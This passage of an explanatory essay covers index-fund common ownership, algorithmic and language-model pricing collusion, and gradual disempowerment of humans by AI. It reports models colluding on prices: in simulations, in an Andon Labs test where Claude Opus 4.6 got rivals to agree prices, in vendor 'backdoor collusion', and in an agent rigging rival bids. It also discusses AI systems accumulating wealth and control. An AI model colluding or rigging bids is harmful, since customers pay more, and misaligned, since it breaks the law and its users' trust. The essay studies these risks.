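Suppose a cost-cutting drive would raise a company's value by $100 million, but the chief executive would need to earn at least $600,000 from it to think it worth the trouble. If her pay rises by 1% of any gain in value, she earns $1 million from the drive and goes ahead. If it rises by only 0.5%, she would earn $500,000, so she doesn't. The company's costs then stay high, and its prices probably do too.

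Index managers could cause the same effect through neglect. Heath and colleagues found that index funds tend to side with executives on pay, which would fit either explanation. But neglect should weaken incentives at every company with a lot of index ownership, whereas under the common ownership hypothesis the effect should be biggest where the same investors own the company's direct competitors.

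Azar and colleagues also think owners could soften competition by failing to demand more of it, which lets company managers enjoy a "quiet life". Rules that stop index managers from trying to influence companies would leave this problem in place. One proposal, by Eric Posner, Fiona Scott Morton and Glen Weyl, would limit investors to 1% of an industry or to shares in a single company within it. A large index manager could then hold shares in only one airline, which defeats the purpose of an index fund.

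### Texas v. BlackRock

In the biggest court case about common ownership, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street in November 2024, claiming that the three managers had used their shares in coal companies to cut coal production and so raise prices. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc.*, the states cited the managers' membership of climate coalitions as evidence that the managers had agreed to act together. Two more states joined later, and the federal government filed a statement supporting the states in May 2025.

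On 1 August 2025, Judge Jeremy Kernodle let most of the claims go ahead. He found it plausible that the three managers could influence the coal companies, since together they owned roughly 24–34% of seven of the nine coal companies in the case, as MLex reports. US antitrust law exempts investors who buy shares purely as an investment, but the judge ruled that the managers didn't qualify at this stage. He was deciding only whether the alleged conduct would break the law, and the states still have to prove that it happened.

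The managers say they never told a coal company to produce less, and that coal output rose during the years in question (Claims Journal, *Vanguard Settles Collusion Suit for $29.5 Million*, 2026). BlackRock also argues that coal declined over the long run because demand from power plants fell.

Vanguard settled in February 2026 for $29.5 million without admitting that it had broken the law. It promised that for five years it would not press companies to cut emissions or threaten to sell their shares to influence them, and it agreed to leave the Principles for Responsible Investment, an investor network. It also agreed to make reasonable efforts to offer savers a choice of voting policy, so the suit has given Vanguard a legal reason to continue the programme that few savers have used.

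BlackRock and State Street are still fighting the case. In March 2026 they asked the judge to throw out part of it, arguing that people who buy electricity are too far removed from the coal market to claim damages. The states opposed this in April, saying that only Iowa and Nebraska were seeking damages for such indirect buyers, according to MLex's *State plaintiffs oppose judgment in US ESG antitrust litigation* (2026). The two managers repeated their argument on 5 May 2026, in the latest filing on Law360's case page, *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc.*

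A win for the states wouldn't prove the common ownership hypothesis. The states accuse the managers of agreeing on a goal and pressing companies to adopt it, while the hypothesis applies even to managers who do nothing. If the problem is that shareholders don't push executives to compete, Vanguard's promises to stay out of companies' decisions could make it slightly worse.

### Pricing software that learns not to compete

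Pricing software doesn't depend on owners influencing managers, because it sets prices itself. If a single program set the prices of two competing hotels to maximise their combined profit, κ would in effect be 1, even if the hotels had no shareholders in common.

More surprisingly, separate programs that each try to maximise one seller's profit can also end up with high prices. Suppose two petrol stations on the same road each earn $1,000 a day at a high price and $400 a day at a low one (all figures are invented). If one undercuts the other, it earns $1,800 a day until the other responds. When the response takes a day, undercutting brings in an extra $800, then costs $600 for every day that both prices stay low, so a two-day price war makes it unprofitable. When software responds within an hour, undercutting brings in only about $33 extra before the price war starts, so even a very short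 one is enough.

People can work this out too, and economists call it tacit collusion. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple programs can learn it by trial and error. Their programs used Q-learning, which keeps a running score of how well each price has done in each situation. But such programs take very long to train, and a competitor may be able to exploit them in the meantime, so they are a fairly remote danger in practice.

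Prices may sometimes stay high even when the programs aren't punishing each other. Hadfield and Koh describe research suggesting that learning programs sometimes stop trying price cuts too early, after a few poor results, and so never learn that competing would be profitable. In that research, forcing the programs to keep experimenting pushed prices back towards the competitive level. If stopping too early is the main cause of high prices, better software might compete harder.

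### Language models as price setters

Language models remove the practical obstacles. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that these models are already trained on a huge range of text, so a seller can use one by giving it ordinary written instructions, with no training period.

Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer ran the first experiments on this, in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). They had language models set prices in repeated simulated markets. The models soon set prices above the normal competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude and they could not communicate with each other. They seem to have done so partly to avoid starting a price war. Harmless-looking changes to the wording of the instructions also changed prices substantially, so a shop owner could unintentionally raise prices across a market by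 how they phrase a request.

*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found another way for models to avoid competing. In its simulated markets, the models decided how much of each of several products their companies would make, and they divided the products between themselves.

Two companies can earn more by dividing products between them than by competing in each one. Suppose both can make two products at no cost, and the price of each product is 12 minus the total amount produced. If they compete in both, each company makes 4 units of each product, sells them at 4 and earns 16 per product, or 32 in total. If they take one product each, each makes 6 units, sells them at 6 and earns 36. Customers then pay 50% more per unit. An outsider would see two companies that specialise, which often has an innocent explanation, such as each being better at making one of the products.

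Newer models can collude openly when their instructions push them towards it. In early 2026 the company Andon Labs tested Claude Opus 4.6 in a simulated contest between vending-machine businesses and told it to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. The model wrote to its competitors and got them to agree on prices, which people could go to prison for in a real market.

These are all simulations, usually with few sellers and simple rules. Real markets have customers who switch, new competitors and changing costs, all of which make it harder to keep prices high. The experiments also leave out the lawyers who might check a model's work at a real company.

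### Rivals that use the same model

Sharing a model could make high prices easier to sustain. If both petrol stations use the same model with the same instructions, each copy can predict that the other will make the same choice. It then compares only two outcomes, $1,000 if both charge the high price and $400 if both charge the low one, so it picks the high price even if the stations will never compete again. Hadfield and Koh describe a related theoretical result, in which programs that can read each other's code cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where ordinary players would betray each other. The effect may partly remain even when rivals use different developers' models, since leading models tend to make similar choices.

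Copies of one model don't automatically cooperate when they act for rivals. In Project Deal, Claude bargained on both sides, and the stronger version still got better prices for its users. Developers train models to follow users' instructions, so a user can tell the model to undercut a rival.

The seller of the agents may have different interests. Hadfield and Koh warn of "backdoor collusion", in which a company sells agents that are good at keeping prices high together. Suppose a software firm takes 2% of the revenue of two competing clients. If one gains $6 million by undercutting the other, which loses $8 million, the software firm loses $40,000. It has the same incentive as an investor who owns equal parts of both clients, and can act on that incentive by changing its product.

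An agent that bargains for several competitors could do similar harm. Suppose two builders bid for a job that would cost one of them $100,000 and the other $110,000, and the customer would pay up to $150,000. If they bid separately, the cheaper builder can't safely ask for much more than $110,000. An agent that prepares both bids could put in one at $149,000 and the other slightly higher, and the customer would think the builders had competed.

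### What the law does about shared software

American antitrust law prohibits competitors from agreeing to fix prices, but a company that charges high prices on its own doesn't break this rule. The rule therefore doesn't cover separate agents that drift towards high prices without any agreement. Shared software is easier to challenge, because the companies have at least signed contracts with the same supplier.

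Courts and regulators have paid most attention to whether that supplier pools its clients' private data. In August 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, alleging that it fed competing landlords' confidential data into its recommendations. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' private data to recommend rents, and to train its models on private data only if the data is at least a year old. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected hotel guests' claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same hotel-pricing software, because licensing it didn't by itself restrain competition. The guests hadn't shown that the software shared one hotel's confidential information with another.

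New York State went further for housing in 2025, passing a law that restricts landlords' use of software that coordinates rents, whether or not its data are public.

A general-purpose language model doesn't fit this approach well. It can give competing shops similar advice without access to their private data, because every copy reasons the same way. Shops that each take that advice separately have probably done nothing illegal, by the logic of the Las Vegas ruling.

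### Evidence from real markets

The clearest field evidence on pricing software comes from German petrol stations, where such software became widely available in 2017. Stephanie Assad and colleagues inferred which stations had adopted it from sudden changes in how often and how quickly each station adjusted its prices. Stations with no competitor nearby didn't raise their margins after adopting the software. Where two stations competed, margins didn't change if only one adopted it, but rose about a year after both did. If the software had raised margins just by judging demand better, the stations without competitors should have gained too. The delay also suggests that the programs, or the people using them, gradually learned not to undercut each other.

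Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim studied rent-setting software in American apartment buildings. They found that it made rents respond faster to the market, so landlords who used it raised rents more in good times and lowered them more in bad times. But they also tested whether these landlords were each maximising their own profit, much as Backus and colleagues tested cereal makers. In this case, the data fitted coordination better. They estimate that coordination added about $25 a month to the average affected rent.

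The same kind of test has found no effect of shared owners on cereal prices and some effect of shared software on rents. Two industries aren't enough to establish a pattern, but we would expect this difference, because any pressure from a fund manager would reach prices less directly. If it has to pass through a board, a pay committee, a chief executive and a pricing department, and half is lost at each step, only a sixteenth reaches the price. Pricing software has no such steps, though a landlord can overrule it. Both software studies also concern programs older than today's language models, which can do more of the work with less supervision.

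Companies have little reason to complain about an agent that makes them money by keeping prices high. A shop owner who checks each of the agent's decisions and compares its results with last year's will conclude that it is doing an excellent job. The customers who pay more as a result never chose the agent, and they see only the price.

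## Whether people can keep the gains and still lose control

Most savers who moved to index funds ended up richer, while a few firms gained the voting power that came with the savers' money. Some AI researchers fear a much larger version of this, which they call gradual disempowerment, in which people get richer from AI but slowly lose their influence over companies and governments.

### How influence could drain away without a revolt

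*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and need most people to obey the law. People influence these institutions openly when they vote or choose what to buy, but being needed also gives them influence that they may never think about.

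Suppose a government gets $80 of every $100 in tax from wages (invented figures). Better schools that raise wages by 10% bring in an extra $8. If AI then does most of the work and wages supply only $10 of every $100, the same wage increase brings in $1, and the finance ministry has more to gain from building power stations for data centres. People's spending could also lose influence if AI-run companies bought mostly from each other. Their consent could matter less too, because officials and soldiers can refuse orders, and a government that uses machines instead has less reason to worry about refusal.

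None of this requires AI systems to rebel, or anyone to make a foolish decision. A bank lets AI approve loans because it is faster and makes fewer mistakes. A ministry lets AI draft regulations because its staff can't keep up. A bank that insists on human loan officers loses customers to one that doesn't. The changes also reinforce each other, because companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on lobbying and on persuading the public. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could become permanent. (*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps improving without interruption.)

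The nearest existing examples are countries that live off oil. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a government funded by AI to these "rentier states", which have less reason to look after their citizens because they don't depend on taxing their work. It says most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil has paid for public jobs, subsidies and health care. Those two countries are arguably better examples for that reason, since their citizens have shared in the gains but can't vote out their rulers. Norway also has plenty of oil, and its people kept control of their government, but it was already a democracy when it found the oil, and most Norwegians still work and pay tax. The paper recommends that governments tax AI early, while they still have a reason to care what citizens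 want.

### "Everyone owns index funds"

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that people may stop earning wages but doubts that humanity would then lose its economic power. People own the capital, meaning the shares, machines and buildings that produce income. If AI systems aren't paid, all of that income goes to human owners. If they are paid, developers can make more copies until competition pushes their wages down to the cost of running them, which leaves them nothing to save. Governments could also tax AI wages at more than 50%. The owners wouldn't need to understand the new economy, because AI could invest for them.

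In a comment on Davidson's essay, Kulveit sums up this reply as "everyone owns index funds" and "state taxes AIs". Most of the dispute is about whether those two protections would hold.

Davidson expects other kinds of trouble. A few people could end up with nearly all the power, or AI systems could be misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their users don't share. He guesses that either of these is about ten times more likely than a future in which developers solve alignment and all humans lose power anyway. He also thinks that handing decisions to a well-aligned AI could be good for people, since human decision-makers are often selfish or incompetent.

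Another commenter points out that the argument about wages would also prove that companies can never grow, because competition pushes their revenue towards their costs too. Yet some companies earn more than they spend and reinvest the difference. AI systems could do the same if the law, or the people who run them, let them keep what they earn. Davidson sees no competitive reason to allow that, because a person can let an AI make money without supervision and still own the proceeds.

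### Indexing an economy that is changing fast

Kulveit's first objection to the index fund reply comes from Beren Millidge's *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024). Within 100 to 200 years of the start of the Industrial Revolution, landowning aristocrats had at most a minor role, although they had seemed perfectly placed to keep their power. At the start they had held most of the capital and controlled politics, and the new factories and railways needed enormous investments.

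Landowners could in theory have sold some land and bought a stake in every new industry, but most of the growth came from companies that didn't exist yet. Many industrialists started with a small loan and built the next factory with the profits from the last, so outsiders had little chance to invest. Index funds have the same problem today, because they can hold every company on a stock exchange but nobody can buy a piece of every startup.

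Millidge adds that even small losses add up if they repeat. If newcomers capture 1% of the wealth in each round of growth, the original owners' share falls to half after 69 rounds. If newcomers capture 50%, which Millidge considers closer to the historical rate, the original owners' share falls below 1% after seven. Shares of the market can shrink quickly even in ordinary times. Pedersen's investor of 1926, who never traded, was down to about 60% of the US market after ten years. At that rate, the investor would own 13% after 40 years.

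But the 1926 investor could have become much richer while owning a smaller share of the market. Kulveit and colleagues similarly distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people have less power compared with AI, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer get what they need.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that people own 99% of all wealth and AI systems own 1%. People's wealth grows by 20% a year after spending, while the AI systems' wealth grows by 30% because they reinvest more and find the best opportunities sooner. After 58 years, the AI systems own just over half of all wealth, and people are about 39,000 times richer than when they started. People could then buy an enormous amount of anything AI can make, but they might not be able to buy much land or energy if AI systems were bidding for them too.

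The aristocrats lost their position to other people, which shows only that one group of owners can replace another. Humanity as a whole would lose out only if the money that leaks away ended up with AI systems that kept it and spent it on their own goals. Millidge concedes that there is little direct commercial reason to build such systems, because a company would rather sell an AI that does what its customers want. Such systems might still appear by mistake, or because competition gradually pushes companies to give their AI more autonomy.

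### Who gets to own the growth

Someone replying on Kulveit's behalf raised the more practical problem that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way at the time to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their AI adviser was. Another commenter answered that the same rules shut out AI systems at least as firmly, so the rules can't explain why AI would overtake people. Davidson agreed that they would instead favour the few people allowed to invest early. Anthropic went public in November 2026, so index funds can now buy its shares, but the growth in its value before then went to earlier investors.

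Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect this kind of inequality to grow. Until now, they argue, the need for workers has limited it. When rich people build more machines without more workers to operate them, each machine becomes less useful, so returns on capital fall and wages rise. If AI can do all the work, that limit disappears. Nearly all income then goes to the owners of capital, and those who start out richest and save the most own a growing share of that capital.

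Index funds can't protect people who don't own any. In 2023 the richest 1% of American households owned 54% of the listed shares held by households, while the poorer half owned 1%. The average household in the top 1% therefore owned about 2,700 times as much stock as the average household in the poorer half. Many poorer families have most of their wealth in a house, which isn't used to build or run AI. *Capital in the 22nd Century* reports that private companies' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Even someone who owns the whole stock market therefore owns a smaller share of the economy than they used to.

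Trammell and Patel's remedy is a steep tax on capital in every major country at once. If one country acted alone, investment would soon move elsewhere, and faster growth would speed up the loss. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and all new investment goes to the other. If capital grows by 5% a year, the low-tax country will have twice as much as the high-tax one in about eight years, but if it grows by 100% a year, this takes about seven months. So the second half of Kulveit's summary, that states can tax AI, depends on governments cooperating better than they usually have on tax.

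Under the essay, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* objects that the heirs of today's rich won't own the future either, because AI systems will know more than investors and end up with most of the capital. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, finds it contradictory to imagine AI powerful enough to do everything in a world where today's property laws still hold. Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Dos Capital* that economic arguments about AI often rest on unstated assumptions, and the durability of property law looks like one of them.

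*Census, Not Sample*, a blog post by someone who works in taxation, proposes getting around the problem of access by having every company, listed or private, issue a few new shares each year to a public fund that belongs to all citizens. The fund wouldn't have to guess which companies will succeed, find willing sellers or value private companies. Existing owners would earn slightly lower returns, and some companies would never get started. The scheme would also cover only companies in the country that adopts it, so a Nigerian fund would get no shares in the leading AI companies if they are in America.

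It would also recreate the voting problem on a larger scale. If each company issued 1% new shares to the fund every year, the fund would own about a third of every company after 40 years, while the Big Three together own roughly 20% of large American companies today. The post suggests pass-through voting, which few savers have used, or legally barring the fund from voting, which would leave the remaining shareholders and the managers in charge.

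### Owning without deciding

Owners may also have little say over what they own. Millidge argues that managers understand a company far better than its investors do, and that someone who owns a little of everything has no strong reason to study any one part of it. If AI ran companies faster than people could follow, owners might eventually do nothing more than receive the payments.

Kulveit's example is the British tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which still collects money in the king's name, although the king no longer decides how much to collect or what to spend it on. David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, makes the same comparison in an interview with Robert Wiblin, asking how kings who once owned everything became figureheads. One of Davidson's commenters replies that the kings' loss of power was hardly quiet or gradual. Charles I was executed after fighting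 Parliament, James II lost his throne, and later kings gave up their powers knowing what had happened to them. If AI systems took power like that, it would be an ordinary takeover. But Millidge notes that many aristocracies lost power peacefully.

The history of index funds supports both sides. As Millidge would predict, savers who owned a little of everything ignored their votes, and the fund managers who held those votes put little effort into any one company. But the savers kept their returns, because a share pays the same dividend whether or not its owner votes. Savers could also leave easily, and many moved to cheaper funds.

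Still, this doesn't show that people can safely stop paying attention. Companies never depended on small savers' votes, and most small shareholders didn't vote before indexing either. Company law, competitors, and large investors who did pay attention protected savers, and all three survived the growth of indexing. By contrast, a strike by nurses or train drivers hurts within days. Gradual disempowerment concerns the loss of that sort of leverage, which indexing didn't affect.

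People who put their savings in index funds also had wages to live on. Davidson asks why property rights would matter more in an AI economy when people already rely on them completely. The answer given on Kulveit's behalf is that workers can recover from losing their savings. Someone who earns $50,000 a year and loses $100,000 to fraud is in serious trouble but can start again. Someone who lives entirely on investments and loses them has no income left and would depend on the government to get the money back.

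Governments did step in when index managers became powerful. The SEC investigated the vote at Exxon, and Vanguard settled with a group of states by promising to stay out of some company decisions. This is good evidence that public authorities can still restrain very large delegates, but weaker evidence that they will do so for the people who delegated, since the SEC's recent changes have mostly strengthened company boards. Officials could also act because judges, regulators and elected politicians were still people with power of their own. If AI did most of a government's work too, that safeguard might not exist.

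Davidson thinks the leaders of the main governments and AI companies would notice such a danger and cooperate to stop it, especially with truthful AI to advise them. The co-authors who joined the discussion are less hopeful. They point out that leaders already ignore good advice, and that people who would all gain from cooperating can still fail to agree on how to split the gains. Some leaders might also accept a century of wealth and power even if it meant their AI took over afterwards.

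### An AI representative for everyone

Perhaps people could keep up if each had an AI representative that worked only for them. It would follow politics, read contracts, negotiate and explain what is going on. Davidson thinks this could fix many of the problems with overseeing governments, and *Gradual Disempowerment* itself recommends developing such AI delegates.

Kulveit supports the idea but doubts it would be enough, because companies and governments would have representatives too. Today someone who sues a large company faces better-paid lawyers, but they are still human, and a clever opponent sometimes beats them. A person with a cheap AI model would face a company that can pay for the best model and let it work on the case for much longer. In Anthropic's market for employees' belongings, described earlier, people with the weaker model got worse prices and hardly noticed. A court case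 or a new law would give a stronger model far more room to use its advantage.

A company's many AI agents would also share one goal, while the agents of a million citizens would have a million different ones. This may disadvantage the citizens less than it seems to, because their agents could find common ground much faster than people can. They might discover in an afternoon that 400,000 customers have the same complaint about a bank and would all accept the same settlement. Researchers know little about how agents of unequal ability bargain in groups of that size, so it is hard to say whether the company's shared goal or the citizens' faster coordination would have the larger effect.

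A government could even things up by giving every citizen an equally capable AI representative and limiting what companies may use against citizens. Kulveit's best guess is that people will need something like this, a state whose purpose is to keep its citizens powerful. But the representatives can't be the main protection against an unresponsive government, because only a responsive one would provide them. The government would have to provide them while voters can still make it do so.

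It also matters whom an institution's AI obeys. Kulveit expects a government's AI to serve the government as an organisation, while the people in charge merely approve what it proposes. If the AI instead obeyed one person, such as a president, that person would gain something close to a dictator's power. Davidson asks why officials in Kulveit's scenario wouldn't foresee their loss of control and change the AI's goals. They might do so if they still understood the AI's work well enough to know what to change.

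### How to tell harmless delegation from loss of control

How much people delegate is a poor measure of whether they have lost control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI systems, argues that deferring to an AI isn't necessarily a problem or a sign of disempowerment. A patient who follows a surgeon's advice hasn't lost control of their life. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a better test, counting people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back.

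By that test, index fund savers aren't disempowered. They gave up some influence, but they can sell their funds, and legislators can change who votes the shares. For AI, the second half of the test is harder to check, because people who are happy with a service rarely try to take a decision back. Nearly all the money at Vanguard stays under the fund's own voting policies, but that would be true whether savers were content or had no real alternative, so the evidence has to come from cases where somebody tries to take a decision back.

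| What to observe | Harmless delegation | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with a good case challenges an AI's decision | A person with the authority to change it understands the case and does so | Staff can't explain the decision, or nobody has the authority to change it |
| An organisation switches its AI off for a week | Work slows down and costs more | Essential work stops, and nobody knows how to do it |
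| Wages supply less of a government's revenue | Public spending still follows what voters ask for | Spending increasingly follows the interests of AI companies, whoever wins elections |
| A majority of a company's owners want a change | Managers make the change or lose their jobs | Owners keep receiving dividends but nothing changes |
| AI-run companies grow faster than others | Their profits reach people, who decide how to use them | The companies keep the profits and spend them on goals no person chose |

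Some of these would be easy to test now. A hospital or tax office could switch off an AI system for a few days each year and record how long its staff take to resume the work and how many mistakes they make. If they take longer every year, the organisation is losing its ability to work without the AI, even if the AI has never made a serious error. One possible reason, from the knowledge-collapse model, is that people who no longer do a job add less to what others know about it. Governments could also publish how often officials overrule an AI's recommendation and what happens when they do.

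Other signs need statistics that nobody yet collects properly. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital, because without that measure a company run by AI for human shareholders looks like any other profitable company. *Who's in Charge?* adds that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. Those teams would still count as human employment, even if the people in them had stopped making the decisions.

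Davidson argues that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, so much of the work can wait until the danger is clearer. That is reasonable if decisions stay about as easy to reverse as they are now. If they become harder to reverse before any harm appears, people may no longer be able to respond by the time they want to.
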